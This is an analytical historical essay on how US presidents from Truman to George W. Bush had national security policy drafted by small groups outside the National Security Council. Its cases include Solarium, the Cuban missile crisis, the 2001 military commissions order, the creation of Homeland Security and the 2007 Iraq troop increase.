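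Cutler took part in almost every stage. He framed the alternatives, sat on the working committee, chaired the Planning Board and presented its draft to the council. The State Department's historians say that the special assistant under Eisenhower ran the process but had no substantive role in it. Solarium is a difficult case for this view because Cutler influenced the policy by deciding which three strategies Eisenhower would compare, even if he was neutral about which to choose.

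The Planning Board brought its disagreements to the council openly. Notes of the council's discussion, published by the Office of the Historian, show that Cutler reduced each disagreement to a paragraph and asked the members to settle them one by one, starting with the nature of the Soviet threat.

NSC 162 drew its military strategy from more than one task force but adopted little of Task Force C's program. The National Park Service summarizes the paper as relying extensively on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union and rejecting direct attempts to "roll back" communism unless the United States was in a position to win. The emphasis on deterrence is close to Task Force B's position, although Task Force A had also suggested a public warning about atomic weapons.

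According to the record published by the Office of the Historian, Dulles told the council during its discussion of the next draft that some of his officials were worried because the text did not specifically bar aggressive action against the Soviet bloc. They had in mind projects such as detaching Albania or attacking the Chinese island of Hainan. Dulles accepted the wording as long as nobody took such action without bringing it to the council first. The members thus agreed that the council would decide on any such action, but the text did not settle whether to allow it.

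The task forces had much less influence on fiscal policy. According to Task Force B's report, all three teams agreed that the country's productive capacity, not the danger of national bankruptcy, set the economic limit on defense spending. Task Force A wanted to keep taxes at their present level or raise them. Yet the adopted paper, whose opening Alpha History reproduces, set two basic problems for American policy, which were to meet the Soviet threat and to avoid "seriously weakening the US economy" in the process. Humphrey argued that to face the threat for a long time, the government had to spend less and do less.

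The concern about cost predated Solarium. A memorandum by the National Security Council (1953) describes a special meeting on 31 March where members heard from outside civilian consultants about security programs "in relation to their costs". Eisenhower had also largely made up his mind. On 16 July he warned the teams that a government that demands more than a free people wants to give must impose more and more controls, until the country becomes a garrison state.

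The cover note to the final paper (National Security Council, 1953) lists the treasury secretary, the budget director and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers among those who adopted it on 29 October. In 1950 the advocates of a build-up had finished their text before most economic officials could bargain over it, but in 1953 those officials were present when the council settled the wording, and their main concern appears near the top of the first page. The procedure was not the only reason for the difference, because the two presidents also wanted different things by the time they approved their papers, and Truman was at war.

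### Two outside panels

Eisenhower's system also allowed for outsiders. Cutler's 1957 rules suggested using civilian consultants, individually or in committees, for particular tasks. Two such panels had very different results.

The first, under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 1955 on the danger of a surprise attack. It urged the government to develop long-range missiles faster and improve its intelligence, and Eisenhower acted on much of this. The second, the Gaither committee, reported in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It asked for more missiles, better protection for American bombers and a very expensive system of fallout shelters. The administration adopted some of the military measures but rejected most of the larger spending, especially the shelters.

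The Gaither committee's program conflicted with the policy that Eisenhower had approved in 1953 and still believed in, which was to pay for a long competition without damaging the economy. Sputnik had frightened the public and newspapers soon obtained the report's gloomy conclusions, which seemed to help the committee, but its members did not control budgets or appointments. Nitze's group in 1950 had a secretary of state to press its case inside the government, while an outside panel like Gaither's disbanded after delivering its report.

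### Did the committees produce mush?

The best-known attack on Eisenhower's system came from Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who in April 1959 called the council "a dangerously misleading facade". He then chaired a Senate subcommittee on how the government made foreign and defense policy. Smith (1988), the council's executive secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, describes its findings in an organizational history of those years. The subcommittee concluded that coordinating committees had led to "excessive compromise" and weakened individual responsibility. Its staff said the committees blurred specific proposals so badly that they did the president a disservice.

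General Maxwell Taylor similarly complained that the Basic National Security Policy, the strategy paper the administration adopted in 1953 and revised every year, "means all things to all people and settles nothing", including how to spend the defense budget. Other critics said council members behaved like ambassadors from their departments, and that the system could continue an old policy but not invent a new one.

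Some of these critics were not neutral. Nitze, Kennan and former secretary of defense Robert Lovett, who all testified to the subcommittee, had served under Truman. The senators also had limited evidence, because Eisenhower had agreed to cooperate only on the understanding that they would study the council's procedures and not the substance of its work.

The State Department's historians accept that the council was, to some extent, constrained by a rigid bureaucratic process, but they argue that critics misunderstood its purpose. Eisenhower used it to review policy. For crises such as Suez in 1956, the confrontations over islands off the Chinese coast and Lebanon in 1958, he relied on telephone calls and small meetings with Dulles and a few others. The council could also force a decision when departments had a real dispute about policy. In 1956 and 1957, State and Defense disagreed over whether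 to send more modern weapons to Korea, and the council decided after discussing three draft papers.

The record of NSC 162 mostly supports this defense, since the board sent its disagreements up to the president instead of hiding them. But the passage on aggressive action supports Taylor, because both sides could accept it only by postponing the real question. NSC 162 also dates from the system's first year, when officials were still arguing about basic strategy, whereas the critics were describing what the system had become six years later.

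Eisenhower ended up less sure of the council than his defenders were. In 1960 he advised Kennedy to get to know it well before reorganizing it. But by the time of his 1965 memoir, he believed that one able official who had the president's trust, helped by a few assistants, would have done the council's work better. Walt Rostow, who wrote a preface to Smith's history, quotes this afterthought from the memoir.

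### What Kennedy dismantled

Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, took over a system that he and many of his colleagues considered rigid and full of paperwork. No executive order had created the Planning Board, so Bundy could end it by not calling it to meet. Abolishing the Operations Coordinating Board did require an order, and within weeks its staff of about fifty had gone and its 45 working groups had stopped. The council itself remained because a statute had created it, but Kennedy called it far less often than Eisenhower had.

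The old strategy paper lasted longer. A civil-military group began a replacement in 1961, and Rostow later worked on another draft, but none reached the council. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, did not want to start what he considered a "theological" argument over general concepts while he was changing the armed forces. He put the substance of military strategy into his own memoranda to the president, so the drafting moved from the council to a department rather than to a task force. In January 1963 Kennedy authorized cancelling the old paper and referred officials to existing policy statements by himself and his cabinet.

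Kennedy used task forces on many other problems, including Berlin, Laos, Vietnam, the Congo and nuclear testing. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, defended the practice to Jackson's subcommittee in August 1961. He said a task force could bring together the people in each department who knew most about a problem and would have to deal with it after the planning. It also drew its authority from the president or another senior official, which gave its work more urgency. Rusk's favorite example was John Foster Dulles's negotiation of the Japanese peace treaty under Truman, which he called practically a one-man task force. Rusk's own job then was "to block off interference from all the agencies over town".

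That was efficient, but some of the interference might have been useful. Rusk himself warned that task forces took a lot of time and people and were unsuited to ordinary business.

Even under Kennedy, who worked informally, the council still edited some drafts written outside it. In March 1961, for example, it discussed a report on the North Atlantic alliance by Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, and a working group drawn mostly from the departments. Members revised the proposed policy directive at the meeting, and Kennedy took the new draft away to consider.

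In April 1961, American-backed exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in a failed invasion of Cuba. Kennedy had considered the plan with an ad hoc group and never brought it to a formal council meeting. Smith thinks that dismantling the old system had little to do with the decision. Most council members were in the ad hoc group anyway. Bundy blamed the fact that the president and his advisers hardly knew one another. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, recalled how hard it was for a professor new to government to challenge the secretaries of state and defense and the Joint Chiefs in open meeting.

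Smith and Bundy had both worked in the new system and had reason to excuse it. But the plan originated under Eisenhower, in the council's committee for covert operations. It was developed through a secret channel, so the Planning Board might not have seen it even if the board had been kept.

### The Executive Committee of October 1962

On the morning of 16 October 1962, Bundy told Kennedy that aerial photographs showed the Soviet Union building missile sites in Cuba. That day Kennedy brought together advisers he had chosen himself, including Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, the treasury secretary, the attorney general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and several senior diplomats. For four days, often at the State Department and without Kennedy, they worked out alternative responses and listed the political, military and economic actions each would require. The main choice was between an air strike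 on the missile sites and a naval blockade of Cuba.

The National Security Council then met three days in a row:

- On 20 October it saw the photographs and discussed the papers, each with the arguments for its option.
- On 21 October it went through a draft of the speech in which Kennedy would tell the public about the missiles and his response. Theodore Sorensen, his special counsel, wrote the draft. Smith notes that Kennedy made numerous policy decisions while agreeing on the exact words.
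- On 22 October it reviewed the military preparations, fixed the objectives of the American response and settled how a "quarantine", the administration's name for the blockade, would work.

Kennedy did not formally create the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, known as ExCom, until 22 October. Its regular members included the vice president, the director of central intelligence and most of the people who had prepared the options. It first met on 23 October, the morning after Kennedy announced the blockade on television.

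An informal group prepared the blockade, the council discussed it and helped to shape the speech, and ExCom managed the consequences, so it is misleading to say that a council committee devised it. Bundy drew much the same distinction in August 1963, when he advised against Rusk and McNamara's wish to reconstitute ExCom for other problems. He wrote that it was good for major decisions with the president present but had "not proved effective at all" in forward planning. He made an exception for the week of 16 to 22 October, though ExCom did not formally exist until the end of that week.

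Even ExCom was too large for one of the most sensitive decisions. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy met a few of its members in the Oval Office. They agreed, without most of the committee knowing, that his brother Robert, the attorney general, would privately assure the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey.

In November 1962, before the Cuban crisis was fully over, the director of central intelligence passed on Eisenhower's criticisms of the way Kennedy worked. Eisenhower wanted weekly meetings at which advisers disagreed in front of the president. He also thought committees set up for one purpose often lacked staff and neglected related problems outside their remit. Bundy replied that the full council was "much too cumbersome" for intensive use and that different presidents needed different methods. But he conceded that the State Department had not coordinated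 the other departments as well as the White House had hoped.

By then the White House had tried one replacement for the old planning system. A small Standing Group of senior officials began meeting weekly in January 1962, but it faded by August for lack of support from its chairman, the State Department's representative. Bundy revived the group in April 1963, enlarged it, and chaired it himself. He wanted it to consider problems "a little less ripe than today's required decisions", such as Cuba a year ahead, and to leave daily business to others.

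## Who wrote the responses to 11 September 2001 and the new Iraq strategy of 2007?

Small White House groups wrote two of the main responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the National Security Council by then had the large professional staff it had lacked under Truman. Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer drafted the order on trying terrorism suspects, and five aides working in secret designed the Department of Homeland Security. The council's staff contributed much more to the Iraq strategy of January 2007. It developed the case for sending more troops and ran the review in which the departments debated that proposal.

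### The lawyers who overtook a working group

A little more than a week after the attacks, Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, set up an interagency group to study how to prosecute captured terrorists. Pierre Prosper, the ambassador at large for war crimes, led it. In a *Washington Post* series on Cheney, Becker and Gellman (2007) write that the group considered federal trials, courts-martial and military commissions, which are wartime tribunals run by the armed forces. The group was temporary, and Gonzales, not the NSC, had created it. So here a small ad hoc group displaced a broader one.

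By late October the White House lawyers had lost patience. According to the New York Times' *How US Rewrote Its Laws on Terrorism* (2004), Timothy Flanigan, Gonzales's deputy, collected the group's research on commissions and took over the matter. He said the government had to be ready in case it caught a major terrorist. The other options were then dropped.

Cheney's staff had never replied to invitations to join Prosper's group, but Cheney's counsel, David Addington, wrote the order. Flanigan told Becker and Gellman that Addington gained his leading role through his "sheer ability to turn out a draft of something in quick time". Addington also knew the 1942 precedent well, in which Franklin Roosevelt used a military commission to try eight Nazi saboteurs who had landed from submarines, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

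The two newspapers disagree about who wrote the legal opinion of 6 November, which concluded that the president could create commissions without asking Congress. Becker and Gellman name John Yoo, and the *New York Times* names Patrick Philbin. Both men worked in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The *Times* saw a copy, so it is probably right that Philbin sent the opinion, though Yoo may have contributed to it.

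On 13 November Cheney took the text to his weekly lunch with President George W. Bush. It then passed through Addington and Flanigan to Bradford Berenson, an associate White House counsel, who was not told that it came from the vice president's office. Berenson took it to Stuart Bowen, the deputy staff secretary, with instructions to prepare it for signature without sending it to the president's senior advisers. Bowen objected that he had handled thousands of presidential documents and had never skipped that review. He gave way when colleagues told him that Bush was waiting and that the order was too sensitive to delay. Bush signed it less than an hour after the lunch.

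Secretary of State Colin Powell learned of the order from CNN. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, sent an aide to find out what had happened. Neither she nor her lawyer, John Bellinger, the senior national security lawyer in the White House, had known about it. All three had thought Prosper's group was still in charge. The drafters had also left out most of the government's experts on military and international law.

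John Ashcroft, the attorney general, did learn of the order before it was issued. On 10 November he went to the White House to complain that the draft gave his department no say in choosing whom to try. His meeting there, with Cheney instead of Bush, was the closest the order came to interagency clearance. According to Yoo and three other officials, Ashcroft did not change Cheney's mind and never got to see the president.

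It is less clear how much Bush knew. Officials told the *Times* that he had agreed in an early discussion that commissions should be one option. Berenson understood that somebody had already gone over the text with Bush but did not know who. Bush had therefore accepted the general idea, but Prosper's group was still debating the details and had not finished a paper comparing commissions with the alternatives.

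### What the order claimed and what the Court said

The order let the military detain and try any foreigner whom the president or his representative judged to have taken part in terrorism or helped with it. It did not guarantee public trials, a right to silence or a presumption of innocence, and a divided panel could impose a death sentence. The Federal Register's *Military Order of November 13, 2001* (2001) cites as its main sources of authority the Constitution, Congress's September resolution authorizing military force, and two sections of the military justice code. The same few lawyers who wrote the order had also written the resolution. Flanigan drafted it with advice from Yoo, and they made its language as broad as possible.

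The commissions were slow to start. By October 2004 the United States held about 560 men at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. It had formally charged four of them and completed no trials.

In June 2006, the Supreme Court ruled five to three in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the commissions could not proceed. The case concerned Salim Hamdan, a former driver for Osama bin Laden. The Court held that the commissions' structure and procedures violated the military justice code and the Geneva Conventions, and that the resolution of September 2001 had not changed this. The code and the conventions were adopted after Roosevelt's order, so that order was a weaker precedent than the drafters had supposed.

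These were the subjects the excluded lawyers knew best. The day after the ruling, the Los Angeles Times' *Military Fought to Abide by War Rules* quoted Donald Guter, the navy's top uniformed lawyer in 2001, as saying he and his colleagues had warned that the plan "would come back to haunt us". He remembered a debate the military lawyers lost, whereas the *New York Times* describes them as largely excluded. Both could be true if most of the arguments came after Bush signed the order, while the Pentagon worked out the rules for trials.

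Still, it isn't clear that consulting them, or Powell and Rice, would have produced a different order. A few weeks later the administration fought openly over whether the Geneva Conventions protected captured al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters. Bellinger warned Rice in a confidential memorandum that denying them protection would break international law. He later discovered that Cheney had read it, because papers written for the national security adviser were also going to the vice president. Powell asked to see Bush on 25 January 2002. That day Gonzales signed a memorandum attacking Powell's position. A White House lawyer told Becker and Gellman that Addington had written it.

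Bush decided against Powell on 7 February, and his statement on how to treat prisoners repeated Addington's proposed formula word for word. The match is stronger evidence of Addington's influence than anyone's recollection. It also suggests that Rice's lawyer and Powell might have lost in November too. But by January they were arguing against a position Cheney had already announced publicly.

Congress passed the Military Commissions Act in response to *Hamdan* (Wittes 2016). The act gave commissions the explicit approval that the drafters had thought unnecessary in 2001. Becker and Gellman conclude that the courts rejected Cheney's broad claims for presidential power but most of his program survived in practice.

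### One plan shown to the cabinet, another kept from it

The government already had a standing body for homeland security when it planned the new department. Bush had created an Office of Homeland Security in the White House on 8 October 2001, led by the former Pennsylvania governor Tom Ridge, and a Homeland Security Council of cabinet members. According to a documentary history by the Department of Homeland Security, the council was meant to do for homeland security what the NSC did for national security. It had to coordinate work spread across more than 40 agencies and about 2,000 appropriations accounts.

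Ridge had no formal authority over most of these agencies or their budgets. Congress could not easily question him either, because White House assistants rarely testify. The administration at first defended this arrangement. According to the Wilson Center, spokesmen pointed out that Ridge met the president three or more times a day, and budget director Mitch Daniels warned against fighting terrorism "by a committee of 535 people", meaning Congress.

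The idea of a single department came from outside the White House. In February 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed an agency that would combine the Border Patrol, the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, introduced a bill along those lines a month after the attacks. He introduced another on 2 May 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

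Ridge's office had meanwhile tried something smaller, a proposal by his policy adviser, Richard Falkenrath, to merge the Coast Guard, Customs and the immigration service into one border agency. Brook, King and colleagues (2006) interviewed several of the people involved for *Legislating Civil Service Reform*, a Naval Postgraduate School study. Bruce Lawlor, another member of Ridge's staff, told them that at some crossings on the southwestern border Customs ran one traffic lane and the immigration service ran the next, with completely different rules.

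The staff took drafts of this plan to every department and tried to get agreement, but cabinet secretaries did not want to lose their agencies. When the plan came up at a meeting with Bush, Lawlor recalled, the secretaries "almost went into revolt", and that ended the plan.

Bush then asked Andrew Card, his chief of staff, for a plan for a whole department. Card gave the work to five White House aides, who called themselves the "G-5" and met in the emergency bunker beneath the White House:

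- Falkenrath and Lawlor, from Ridge's office.
- Mark Everson, a financial management official from the budget office.
- Joel Kaplan, a White House aide.
- Berenson, the lawyer who had carried the military order to Bowen.

They reported to Card, his deputy Joshua Bolten, Daniels, Gonzales and Nick Calio, who handled relations with Congress. Brook and colleagues do not list Ridge among them, but two of his senior staff were in the group, so his office was better represented than any department. The Homeland Security Council was the obvious place to discuss such a plan, but its members ran the agencies that the plan would move, and the White House did not warn the cabinet.

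The group had a broad mandate and little expertise in reorganizing governments. Light writes in *The Homeland Security Hash* that they considered adding the FBI, the National Guard and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Falkenrath phoned a friend for help choosing a nuclear research laboratory, and the friend suggested Livermore. Lawlor said the plan had three main divisions until Cheney asked for more work on bioterrorism, which became a fourth.

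The cabinet met at 9 a.m. on 6 June. Bush told the members his plan and asked whether they had questions. By Lawlor's account, all of them accepted it, "with maybe one exception". Bush announced the department on television that evening.

These two attempts are a useful comparison because they were made within months of each other, involved some of the same people and threatened the same departments. Only the second plan, which was kept secret and skipped clearance, survived. But Bush had also personally ordered that plan, and by then Congress might have created a department without him.

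### Why the White House changed its mind

Researchers give different reasons for the reversal. A report by the Congressional Research Service (2003) suggests that the limited success of Ridge's office as a coordinator may have prompted the proposal. *The Creation of the Department of Homeland Security*, a conference paper, argues that Karl Rove, Bush's chief political strategist, took the issue from Senate Democrats to help Republicans in the November elections. Light also emphasizes the elections. He notes that the announcement overshadowed that day's Senate testimony by Coleen Rowley, an FBI agent whose superiors had refused before the attacks to let her office seek a warrant to search a suspect's computer.

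Ridge's earlier border plan shows that some officials wanted a reorganization for practical reasons, but the Senate bill and the coming election better explain why the White House moved from three agencies to twenty-two, and why it did so that June. Kaplan acknowledged a sense in the White House that "this was sort of going to happen anyway".

The secrecy left gaps in the design. When Falkenrath finally met congressional staff, he found that each had "some little angle on something that we hadn't thought of". Light points out that the new department had no policy planning staff or chief intelligence officer until 2005. Some of its later troubles had other causes, such as high turnover and the dozens of congressional committees that kept their old jurisdictions.

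### What Congress changed

Bush sent Congress a draft bill on 18 June, less than two weeks after his speech. None of the five knew much about civil service law, so they called in the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees federal employment. Its experts had little time, and the section on employees stayed very general. That section allowed the secretary of the new department and the head of the personnel office to set up a new employment system "notwithstanding" most of the existing law.

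This short passage caused the longest fight. The House passed the bill by 295 votes to 132 on 26 July. Its version kept the new powers but would have let them expire after five years. According to the Congressional Research Service, Lieberman's alternative in the Senate would have protected the pay and conditions of employees who moved to the department. The federal employee unions supported these protections. By the end of September, the Senate was deadlocked.

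The November elections broke the deadlock. Two Democratic senators lost their seats after campaigns in which the bill was a prominent issue, and the Senate passed it on 19 November by 90 votes to 9. Bush signed it six days later. Brook and colleagues think the secrecy and vague wording helped get the law passed but led to another round of disputes over regulations and in the courts.

Congress also added to the plan. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the final act let airline pilots carry firearms in the cockpit and moved the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms from the Treasury to the Justice Department. But after debating the plan for five months, Congress kept most of the structure that the five aides had designed and Bush had announced in June. When the department opened in January 2003, four of its five directorates corresponded to the four divisions in his speech,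 though one had been renamed. The fifth handled management.

The standing office did publish its own strategy in July 2002, the *National Strategy for Homeland Security*, which set out to prevent terrorist attacks, reduce the country's vulnerability and limit the damage from any attack that succeeded. By then Bush had decided the biggest organizational question. Ridge was also running another temporary body, an office within the budget office that planned the transition to the new department. Members of Ridge's own staff who worked there had to keep separate files, e-mail addresses and funds.

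### The Homeland Security Council after 2002

The same act made the Homeland Security Council a statutory body, though the temporary group that planned the legislation had not consulted the council.

The Homeland Security Council lost its separate staff in 2009, when Barack Obama merged it with the NSC's to form a single National Security Staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that he kept both the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser. The homeland security adviser could still go directly to the president but now reported to the national security adviser within the organization. The council still existed in law, but the 2002 act's requirement that it have a staff under a civilian executive secretary did not keep the two staffs apart.

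### Four reviews of the war in Iraq

By late 2006 Iraq was close to full civil war, and Bush had replaced Donald Rumsfeld as secretary of defense after the Republicans lost control of Congress. Several groups were reconsidering the strategy at the same time, and their advice conflicted.

| Review | Who did the work | What they favored | How it reached Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Study Group | Ten prominent figures, five from each party, led by James Baker and Lee Hamilton | Training Iraqi forces, talking to Iran and Syria, and withdrawing most combat brigades by early 2008 if conditions allowed | A public report, delivered on 6 December |
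| Joint Chiefs' review | A group of colonels and other officers working for the service chiefs | The chiefs doubted that a large increase would work and worried about the strain on the army | A meeting at the Pentagon on 13 December |
| NSC staff's review | The staff of Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, and later an interagency group under his deputy, J. D. Crouch | Several options, including more troops to protect people in Baghdad | Hadley's regular contact with Bush, and council meetings |
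| *Choosing Victory* | Frederick Kagan of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, with the retired general Jack Keane | A large and sustained increase, mainly in Baghdad | Keane met Bush on 11 December, and he and Kagan briefed Cheney |

On 10 January 2007 Bush announced that he would send more than 20,000 additional troops, most of them in five brigades for Baghdad. This was closest to what Kagan and Keane had recommended in their paper, but the NSC staff had been discussing the idea before Kagan's team met. Meghan O'Sullivan, who handled Iraq for Hadley, and some of her colleagues had been questioning the existing strategy since the summer of 2006. In October William Luti, also on the staff, drew up a case for sending more troops.

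The staff's work mattered because the departments were unlikely to propose a large troop increase. George Casey, the commander in Iraq, wanted to keep transferring responsibility to Iraqi forces and favored a smaller increase. Officials at the State Department doubted that American soldiers could stop Iraqis from fighting each other. If Hadley had only collected the departments' positions, as he would have done under most of Cutler's 1957 rules, Bush might have received no serious plan for a large increase from inside the government. In 2001 Addington had also supplied an option that the departments were not ready to offer. But Hadley's staff put theirs into a review where the State Department and the military both argued against it.

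The outside paper still helped by giving a more detailed account of how many units Baghdad would need. Keane had been the army's second-ranking officer, and his support made it easier for Bush to overrule serving generals.

The other two reviews also influenced the policy. Bush rejected the study group's proposal for a diplomatic opening to Iran and Syria, but in his speech he credited the group with the idea of placing more American advisers in Iraqi units. The group had also written that it could support a temporary increase in troops if the commander in Iraq thought it would help, a statement the White House could quote. The chiefs did not stop the increase, but Bush responded to their concern about strain by agreeing to enlarge the army and the Marine Corps.

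It is unclear how much the staff changed Bush's mind. Bush did not want to withdraw, and Hadley knew this when he asked his staff to look for alternatives, so Hadley may have been developing a decision that Bush was already inclined to make. Participants also divide the credit differently. Keane's admirers stress his access to Bush and Cheney, while former NSC officials stress their own work in the autumn. Both groups gave most of their accounts after violence in Iraq had fallen, when they had more reason to claim credit.

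## Why do leaders take the drafting outside the council?

Leaders take drafting outside the council mainly to control who can change the text. Speed and secrecy matter too, but they explain overnight decisions better than strategy papers that take two months. Leaders tend to involve more people again when they need money, legal authority or departments willing to carry out the plan.

### Six reasons and what each predicts

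Leaders rarely write down why they bypassed a committee, and they often have several reasons at once. Still, who joins the small group and what happens to its paper should differ depending on the reason.

| Reason | How a small group helps | What we should see if this was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fewer people have to meet, read and comment | The government uses the result quickly |
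| Secrecy | Fewer people can leak | Everyone without a need to know stays out, whatever their views |
| Excluding an opponent | The person most likely to object cannot bargain over the draft | An office with an obvious stake is missing, while less affected people see the text |
| Expertise | The drafters know things that council members and their staff do not | The members are specialists, including some who disagree with the leader |
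| A clear choice | Nobody has to find wording that every department can accept | The leader receives sharply different options, or one option without hedging |
| Distrust of an imposed body | The leader avoids advisers whom the legislature chose | The leader avoids the council in quiet periods as well as in crises |

By these tests, speed is a weak explanation for the 2001 order on military commissions, since the government had not completed a trial three years later. Secrecy and exclusion are harder to tell apart, because the people most likely to leak a plan are often the ones who oppose it. In 1950 the evidence points to exclusion, because Paul Nitze's group showed drafts of NSC-68 to a physicist and a foundation president while the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, knew little about them.

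A small experiment supports the idea that experts gain influence in a crisis. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member without power. The expert was more likely to be named the most influential person when competent, but the leader was when the expert was incompetent. In government, though, someone has to choose the experts before anyone knows how good their advice will be, and leaders may choose people who already agree with them.

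### What each extra reader costs

Suppose, for illustration, that each office reviewing a draft has a 90% chance of passing it unchanged, independently of the others. The chance that every office passes it is 81% with two offices (0.9 × 0.9) and about 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰). No office is being obstructive, since each wants changes to only one draft in ten.

Offices' objections tend to coincide because they often react to the same things in a draft. Suppose half of all drafts are routine and every office passes them, while the other half are controversial and each office passes them with probability 0.8. Each office still passes 90% of drafts overall, but all ten offices now pass the same draft about 55% of the time. Offices also react to each other's changes, which can delay approval. If the treasury deletes a paragraph, the defense department may object to the new version and start another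 round.

A deadline or the president's backing also makes each office more likely to accept a draft unchanged. If the White House treats silence by Friday as consent, busy officials let through sentences they would otherwise rewrite. If they know the president wants the paper, they need a better reason to object. Suppose these pressures raise each office's probability of accepting the draft unchanged to 0.98. Ten offices then all accept it about 82% of the time, slightly more often than two offices did without the pressure. A president who is willing to apply such pressure therefore has less need for a small group.

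The calculation changes most when one office is a known opponent. Suppose nine of the ten offices each pass a draft with probability 0.9, and the tenth with probability 0.1. The draft survives unchanged about 4% of the time. Removing the opponent raises this to 39%. If all ten offices had passed the draft with probability 0.9, removing one would have raised its chances only from 35% to 39%. So a leader who wants to protect a text gains far more by leaving out a known opponent than by leaving out an ordinary office.

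None of this says whether the text is any good. A draft that passes unchanged may have kept its mistakes.

### Does authority centralize in a crisis?

Researchers have long expected crises to concentrate decisions in fewer hands. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin reconsidered this "centralization thesis" in a 1993 article that Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management*. They separated three claims that people often run together:

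- A few executives and their closest advisers make the decisions.
- Central government takes over from local and regional authorities.
- The public and the legislature accept stronger leadership and less scrutiny.

The claim about small groups matters most for councils and has the most support, much of it from studies of presidents and their advisers during international confrontations. When the three researchers also looked at disasters, riots and accidents, they found many cases that did not fit the claim and sorted them into seven other patterns.

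In some of these cases, people lower down took over. During the Apollo 13 flight, ground controllers gradually gave the astronauts a larger part in bringing their damaged spacecraft home. In others, an overloaded leader delegated the work. Richard Nixon, preoccupied with the Watergate scandal, left much of the American response to the 1973 Yom Kippur War to his adviser Henry Kissinger. Elsewhere, officials froze, chose not to act, or insisted that the problem belonged to another agency. Departments also kept fighting each other, partly because a crisis could decide their future budgets.

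't Hart and colleagues suggest that agencies put their differences aside when they think they have only minutes or hours to act. When they have longer, or the first sense of urgency fades, the rivalries return. For a government with a formal hierarchy and little time pressure, 't Hart and colleagues predict centralization and fights between agencies at the same time.

If they are right, officials write strategy papers under the conditions that most encourage fights between departments, and forming a small group is often a way to win one. This fits 1950 well, when Nitze's group had two months and the main threat to its paper was a dispute over the defense budget.

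But these are hypotheses the researchers offered for others to test. They chose their cases to illustrate the patterns, so we cannot infer from them how common each pattern is. They also warn that perceived time pressure needs careful measurement. A White House can create that pressure by setting an early deadline, in which case the shortage of time partly results from its wish to bypass people.

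### A council that presidents did not ask for

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Flawed by Design* that presidents had another reason to distrust the National Security Council, which Truman accepted as a concession to get something else he wanted. She describes the council as an accidental by-product of this compromise, and says rival departments and legislators shaped the new security agencies to protect their own interests.

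American Foreign Relations' *National Security Council Origins* traces the council to Harry Truman's December 1945 proposal to unify the armed services. The navy objected, and its secretary, James Forrestal, did not want to lose his cabinet seat and direct access to the president. He asked Ferdinand Eberstadt, a former business associate, for an alternative. Eberstadt recommended keeping the services separate and coordinating them through several new bodies, including a council chaired by the president.

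Truman's advisers suspected that any group imposed by Congress would take over some of the president's power, so his own proposal left the council out. He accepted one only when the navy's supporters seemed about to defeat unification. His staff then edited the text, turning a precisely defined council, whose executive director the Senate would confirm, into a purely advisory group with a staff chosen by the president.

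The argument continued after the law passed. According to American Foreign Relations, defense officials wanted the council housed with the military and chaired by the secretary of defense when the president was absent. Truman put it in the Executive Office Building and had the secretary of state chair it in his absence.

Bryan Mabee, another political scientist, thinks Zegart explains the bargaining well but neglects the timing. In *Historical Institutionalism and Foreign Policy Analysis* (2010), he points out that earlier attempts to unify the services had failed. He argues that Pearl Harbor and the Second World War made reform possible, and that the council then lasted because presidents gained power over foreign policy and came to use the council. An official White House history also stresses practical need, since the informal methods of the war years "were not suitable for the long haul".

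These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The Congressional Research Service found that the council was among the least controversial parts of the 1947 act, and that by May 1946 the army and navy had agreed on some form of central coordination. Most people involved wanted a coordinating body, but Truman's advisers successfully opposed giving it authority over the president.

Their victory also made the council more useful to later presidents. Zegart considers the council the only one of the three agencies she studied to overcome its bad start, because presidents used loopholes in the act to reinvent the staff. Distrust of an imposed body should therefore matter less once the president controls its staff. Such distrust helps explain Truman's absences before the Korean War, but it does little to explain why the drafters in 2001 bypassed the national security adviser, whom George W.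 Bush had appointed himself.

### Getting a clear choice without leaving the council

Committees that seek agreement give leaders a reason to go elsewhere. In 1966 Lyndon Johnson put the State Department in charge of a new set of interagency committees. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department showed little enthusiasm and settled for consensus opinions. Johnson made the main decisions on Vietnam at Tuesday lunches with his secretaries of state and defense and a few others. He had relied on informal advice before 1966, so the weak committees probably confirmed the habit.

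Nixon tried to solve the problem inside the council. He said he wanted distinct options to choose from, not a consensus he could only accept or reject. Six interdepartmental groups prepared the basic studies, and Kissinger chaired the committees above them, including one for crises. This kept far more of the work within the council system. But it gave Kissinger control of nearly the whole system, and critics thought he stifled dissent.

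Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, proposed a different remedy. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he wanted the president to organize disagreement instead of suppressing it or leaving it to departmental bargaining. The president would need to do three things:

1. Make sure that somebody argues for each serious option.
2. Compensate for inequalities between the advocates, for instance when one of them lacks a staff.
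3. Find faults in the process before they affect the decision.

George argued that the national security adviser should run this debate as its "custodian-manager", and should not also recommend policies, defend them in public, protect the president's political position or carry out decisions. He reasoned that someone who wants a particular result will struggle to manage the debate fairly. Kissinger held several of these roles at once, and from September 1973 he was also secretary of state.

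George called his proposal a "mixed system" because it combined central management with open argument and could bring in advocates from outside the organization. Whether a group is permanent matters little by this standard. Eisenhower's temporary Solarium teams came close to George's model because each had to argue for a different strategy. Nitze's group did not, since Truman received no rival draft.

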